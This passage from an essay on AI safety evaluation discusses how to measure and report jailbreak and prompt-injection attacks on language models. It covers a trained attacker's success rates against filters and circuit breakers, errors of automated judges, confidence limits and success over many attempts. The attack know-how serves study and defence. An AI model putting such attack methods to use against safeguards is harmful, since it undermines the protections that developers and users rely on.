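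The researchers trained IHO on 60 JailbreakBench requests and kept the other 40 for testing. For each request, nearly every attack got 512 responses from the target, and the request counted as broken if any response scored above 0.8. The table shows results on the 40 test requests. GCG can't run through the filter.

| Target | GCG | Best other attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 88% | 97% |
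| Qwen2.5-7B with a filter | not applicable | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers and a filter | not applicable | 20% | 57% |

The equal budgets don't include IHO's training. Six rounds of 15,360 prompts add about 1,500 responses for each of the 60 training requests. This is reasonable for an attacker who will reuse the trained model, but other attacks might also have improved with four times as many tries.

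The researchers then attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed filter, using 128 tries per request. IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests when trained on GLM itself and on 92.5% when trained on a Qwen model. The two rival attacks reached 22.5% and 27.5%. Training on the weaker Qwen model may have helped because it produced more early successes to learn from.

IHO isn't yet as convenient as AutoAttack. An attacker trained on a weak model often does badly against a much stronger one, and vice versa, so evaluators may have to train a new attacker for each system. Evaluators may also lose access to a system. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for red teaming.

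### Errors of automated judges

Unlike image attacks, a reference attack for language models also needs a reliable judge. False positives accumulate as an attack draws more responses. With 512 tries per request and independent errors, a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses would report a success on 92% of requests to a perfectly safe model.

The IHO study sets a high threshold of 0.8 for this reason. At a threshold of 0.5, IHO's success rate on the test requests was between 97% and 100% for every open model, including the best-defended ones. At 0.8, the success rate against a version of Llama 3 trained to resist attacks on its internal activity fell from 100% to 45%.

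IHO's advantage also depends on the judge. Against circuit breakers, IHO scored 72% and the untrained version of the same attack scored 25% under StrongREJECT, the judge IHO was trained with. Under HarmBench's classifier, the scores were 60% and 50%. On ordinary Llama 3 8B, both attacks scored 88% under HarmBench's classifier. IHO still did better on most targets, but some of its improvement under StrongREJECT probably came from learning what that judge rewards.

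To measure StrongREJECT's errors directly, one of the researchers labelled responses it had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The largest error found was for the untrained attack on circuit breakers, where StrongREJECT counted successes on 36.7% of the 60 training requests, but the human labels supported only 11.7%, or seven requests. That comparison used only 65 flagged responses and one annotator.

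For other attacks, the researchers labelled about 100 responses to estimate the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful (p). If the judge flagged K responses to a request, they estimated the chance of at least one real success as 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a precision of 30% and three flagged responses, that is 66%. This estimate is too high if the judge makes the same mistake on all the responses to a request. It also leaves out harmful responses that scored below 0.8. After the correction, IHO still did much better than the untrained attack.

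Testing a judge on ordinary responses isn't enough, because attacks change what the responses look like. According to the IHO study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of standard judges fell to nearly random when the attack and target model changed. Circuit breakers often make a model produce empty or garbled text. When the IHO researchers compared judges, one counted empty responses as successful attacks, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high harm scores to toxic gibberish. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for responses from the attack and system under test, including some that the judge marked as harmless.

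## How to report an attack that failed

Evaluators typically summarize a failed attack as "Robust: 2% ASR", which leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret the result. The 2% could be one success in 50 attempts or 160 in 8,000. The attack could have passed every check in the previous section or contained a bug. Readers need to know how precisely the evaluators measured the success rate of the attacks they ran, and how much better a different attacker might do.

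### Sampling error and the evaluation gap

Suppose an attack fails in all of n independent test cases. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 50 test cases, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds in at most 5.8% of such cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a success.

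The formula applies only to independent cases, and repeated attempts at one case are not independent. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt. Counting environments instead gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the share of similar environments where an attack would succeed at least once in ten attempts. This limit also assumes that the environments are a random sample of those the agent will encounter, but Anthropic selected them.

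Missed successes matter more when the measured success rate is low. If a person rereads 100 failed attempts and finds no success that the judge overlooked, the miss rate could still be as high as 3.0% by the formula, which is more than a measured success rate of 2%.

A confidence limit on one attack's success rate does not apply to a stronger attack. For Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without the extra filters that look for injected instructions, 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If the 8,000 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 2.3% to 3.0%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

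The evaluation gap in the first test was therefore at least 88 percentage points. Repeating the first attack more often would have narrowed the interval around 2.68% but would not have revealed the gap. Opus 5 also looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker (2.68% compared with 9.26%), but less safe against the second (90.93% compared with 56.87%).

Evaluators should report sampling error as an interval and discuss the evaluation gap separately, in words. Widening the interval to allow for better attacks would present a guess as a measurement, because nobody can calculate the gap.

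Many evaluators don't report even the uncertainty they can calculate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The omission matters because the test sets are small. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), which argues that safety evaluations of language models are unreliable, notes that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts and that some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 42% to 58%.

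### Success per attempt and success at N

The ranking of two systems can reverse depending on whether evaluators count attempts or test cases. Anthropic also ran Shade against agents that operate a graphical interface, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
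|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 with thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |

Fable 5 did better on a single attempt, but the attacker eventually broke it in more scenarios. In the four scenarios where Opus 5 failed at all, 12.5% of attempts worked. In Fable 5's six, only 5.8% did. If every attempt in a vulnerable scenario had the same chance s of working, and v of the 14 scenarios were vulnerable, the success at N would be

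(v/14) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

By this formula, Opus 5 is easier to break with up to 13 attempts, and Fable 5 is easier to break with 14 or more. The difference between four and six scenarios could easily be chance, so these results don't show which model is safer against a persistent attacker.

Readers can't convert between an attack's success rate with one attempt and its rate with N attempts without knowing how much the cases vary in vulnerability. According to the news site The Decoder, a strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark broke Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all the cases had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Evaluators should therefore report success rates for several values of N, including one and the largest number of attempts that an attacker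 within the threat model could make.

### What a reader needs to know

Evaluators should write part of the report before testing begins. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise evaluators could stop at whatever number gives the result they prefer. Evaluators should also state beforehand what result would change their conclusion. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it is unclear how high a score on Anthropic's biology tests would have triggered the next safety threshold.

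Along with the threat model, a report should describe the system exactly, including its filters. In the first coding test, one of Anthropic's filters redirected most of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. The 9.26% success rate was therefore mostly a result for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this isn't a fair test of Fable 5.1 because the filter had already removed the requests it classed as dangerous.

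Evaluators also have to say which attacks they counted when calculating the success rate. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered. This is sensible, since an agent that never opens a malicious email hasn't resisted it. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed but the agent never reads 600 of them, the success rate is 2% of all attacks and 5% of those it read.

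A report should give the result of each attack separately and explain how the evaluators adapted the attack to the system. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests to test Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts produced most of the successes, while fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked. An average over both kinds would depend largely on how many of each the researchers chose to run.

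For a gradient-based attack, the reader needs the objective, the gradient estimator, and the number of samples per step, steps, candidates and restarts. Minor details of the code matter too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, token filter and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) lowered it to 47%. On a Llama 2 model, mishandling one whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. Such errors are hard to notice because the whitespace often disappears when the software converts tokens to text. Publishing the code is the easiest way to report these details.

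The attack budget should include compute, queries and human time. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate. They also want evaluators to distinguish attacks that test one finished prompt from those that judge many responses as they run.

The choice of judge can change a result by more than the sampling error. Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, to about 5.3 million responses and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. They suggest reporting results from more than one judge and having a person check about 100 responses whenever an attack or defence is new.

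A strict panel of judges tends to undercount successful attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. If each judge caught 80% of real successes, independently of the others, the panel would catch only 74%. This protects against false alarms, but a cautious claim of safety should risk overstating the attack's success rate rather than understating it.

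Finally, evaluators should list which checks the attack passed, which it failed, and which plausible attacks they didn't try.

### A model report

Suppose a company tests an email assistant called Larch and announces that it is "robust: 2% ASR". A full report of the same tests might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larch 1.3, which uses a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0.7, with no separate filters |
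| Threat model | The attacker writes one email that Larch will read, and wants Larch to take an unauthorized action. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the prompts, the tools and the user's task, but can't change the user's instructions. |
| Test cases | 50, drawn at random from 400 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. 35 goals need one tool call and 15 need at least three. When the user requested the same actions, Larch completed 48 of 50. |
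| Attacks | (a) GCG-style search over 30 tokens; (b) the same search with random swaps; (c) black-box search in which a language model rewrites the whole email. The evaluators adapted each attack to Larch using 20 other cases. |
| Gradient estimator | Score-function estimator with eight sampled responses per step, aimed at the first tool call |
| Search budget | 400 steps of 256 candidates for (a) and (b); 100 emails per run for (c); four runs per case from different starting points; 920 GPU-hours and three weeks of one engineer's time in total |
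| Responses per finished email | Five, so each attack had 20 scored attempts per case |
| Results | (a) 2.0% of attempts, 6 of 50 cases; (b) 1.7%, 5 cases; (c) 4.6%, 9 cases. At least one attack succeeded in 11 cases (22%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 36%). |
| Judge | A program that inspects the mailbox and calendar. A person confirmed all 83 recorded successes and found no missed ones in 300 failed attempts, which allows a miss rate of up to 1.0%. |
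| Checks passed | Attack (a) found 17 of 20 planted weaknesses that needed one tool call. Doubling its steps broke no more cases. |
| Checks failed | Attack (a) did little better than random swaps. It found only 4 of 20 planted weaknesses that needed three tool calls. |
| Not tried | Human red teamers, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, attachments, several emails at once, languages other than English |

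The evaluators could then conclude:

> We ran three automated attacks on 50 cases, with 20 scored attempts per attack in each case. At least one attack succeeded in 11 cases, all of which needed only one tool call. None succeeded in the 15 cases that needed more than one, but these attacks might succeed in up to 18% of such cases. Our gradient-based attack also missed most of the weaknesses we planted in those cases. We can't say how often human attackers or better automated attacks would succeed.

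The company's 2% figure was accurate, but it was only one attack's average success rate per attempt, and another attack in the same tests succeeded more than twice as often. Nothing in the full report supports the word "robust".

### What developers publish

The developers of leading models already report many of these items in their system cards, the safety documents released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the jailbreak tests were run without the filters OpenAI uses in production, and it gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of attacks. Half of those attacks came from a program whose attacks OpenAI hadn't used to train the model. For attackers that adapt over a conversation, the card plots how often the model withstands all n attempts.

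The prompt injection results are less informative. OpenAI reports that the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over individual queries. Without results for each scenario, readers can't tell from this average how often an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed.

Anthropic reports results per attempt and per scenario, with and without its extra filters. It calls Shade's threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario or make 200 attempts unnoticed. It also discloses that a changed default setting led Gray Swan to label some earlier runs "without thinking" when they had used thinking. But Anthropic's tables give no margins of error, and its account of Shade omits the compute used to train it.

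The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, worked with Gray Swan and model developers on a shared benchmark with 37 scenarios based on public attack competitions. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks from the benchmark that had worked on several models. The comparison between Claude and other companies' models isn't exact, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with some safeguards switched off and Anthropic doesn't know which safeguards the other models had. Ulurmak and Kurban examined leading models and found no broad safety protocol that developers consistently applied to all of them.

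People often leave out the qualifications when they retell the results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even with that result, the same attacks could succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The article also reported that attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic later published a rate of 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changing how some safeguards worked during the test. In a later set of browser tests, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 environments with the safeguards off and in none with them on.

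A result from one kind of task is weak evidence about another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

It helps to word a failed attack as a claim about the search. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". Readers need to know how hard Anthropic looked to judge how much weight to give this claim. OpenAI similarly cautioned about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

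### Objections to fuller reports

Better reports can require larger tests. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that demanding these could exclude academic groups, because attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt. They also point out that 50 requests can be enough to show that an attack works if the effect is large.

That defence of small samples doesn't apply to failed attacks. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the system is clearly vulnerable. If it fails on all 50, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 requests with no successes. With GCG's original settings, that requires testing about 77 million candidate suffixes. Evaluators who don't have the compute for this can still publish the 5.8% upper bound. Most of the other items take little effort to report, because the evaluators already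 know their settings, budget and judge. Beyer and colleagues suggest that new benchmarks include a small set of requests for development and reserve the full set for headline claims.

Detailed reports could also help attackers. Working prompts clearly would, but readers don't need them to interpret a success rate. Confidence intervals, judge errors and numbers of attempts are of little use to an attacker. The list of failed checks and untried attacks is more sensitive, because attackers could use it to decide what to try. When Anthropic asked another of its models to review a draft of its alignment assessment for omissions, it said that it didn't want to draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model. Developers could give the sensitive parts to an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could confirm publicly that the summary is fair. They could also delay publishing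 a weakness until they have fixed it, though this helps less with models that people can download.

By Kaur's ratio, a failed attack is good evidence of safety if the attack usually succeeds against unsafe systems and rarely against safe ones. Readers would therefore be wrong to dismiss every negative result, though a long list of caveats may lead them to. A reader who sees only "2% ASR" can't tell a strong test from a weak one and has good reason to distrust both. Reporting results on planted weaknesses gives the reader a rough idea of how strong the attack was.

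The incentives are a more serious problem. A developer who lists ten untried attacks may look worse than a competitor who ran fewer tests and lists none, so voluntary disclosure penalizes the more careful company. Requiring everyone to fill in the same form, with any blanks visible to readers, would avoid this. For academic work, Beyer and colleagues want conferences to impose such requirements and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.
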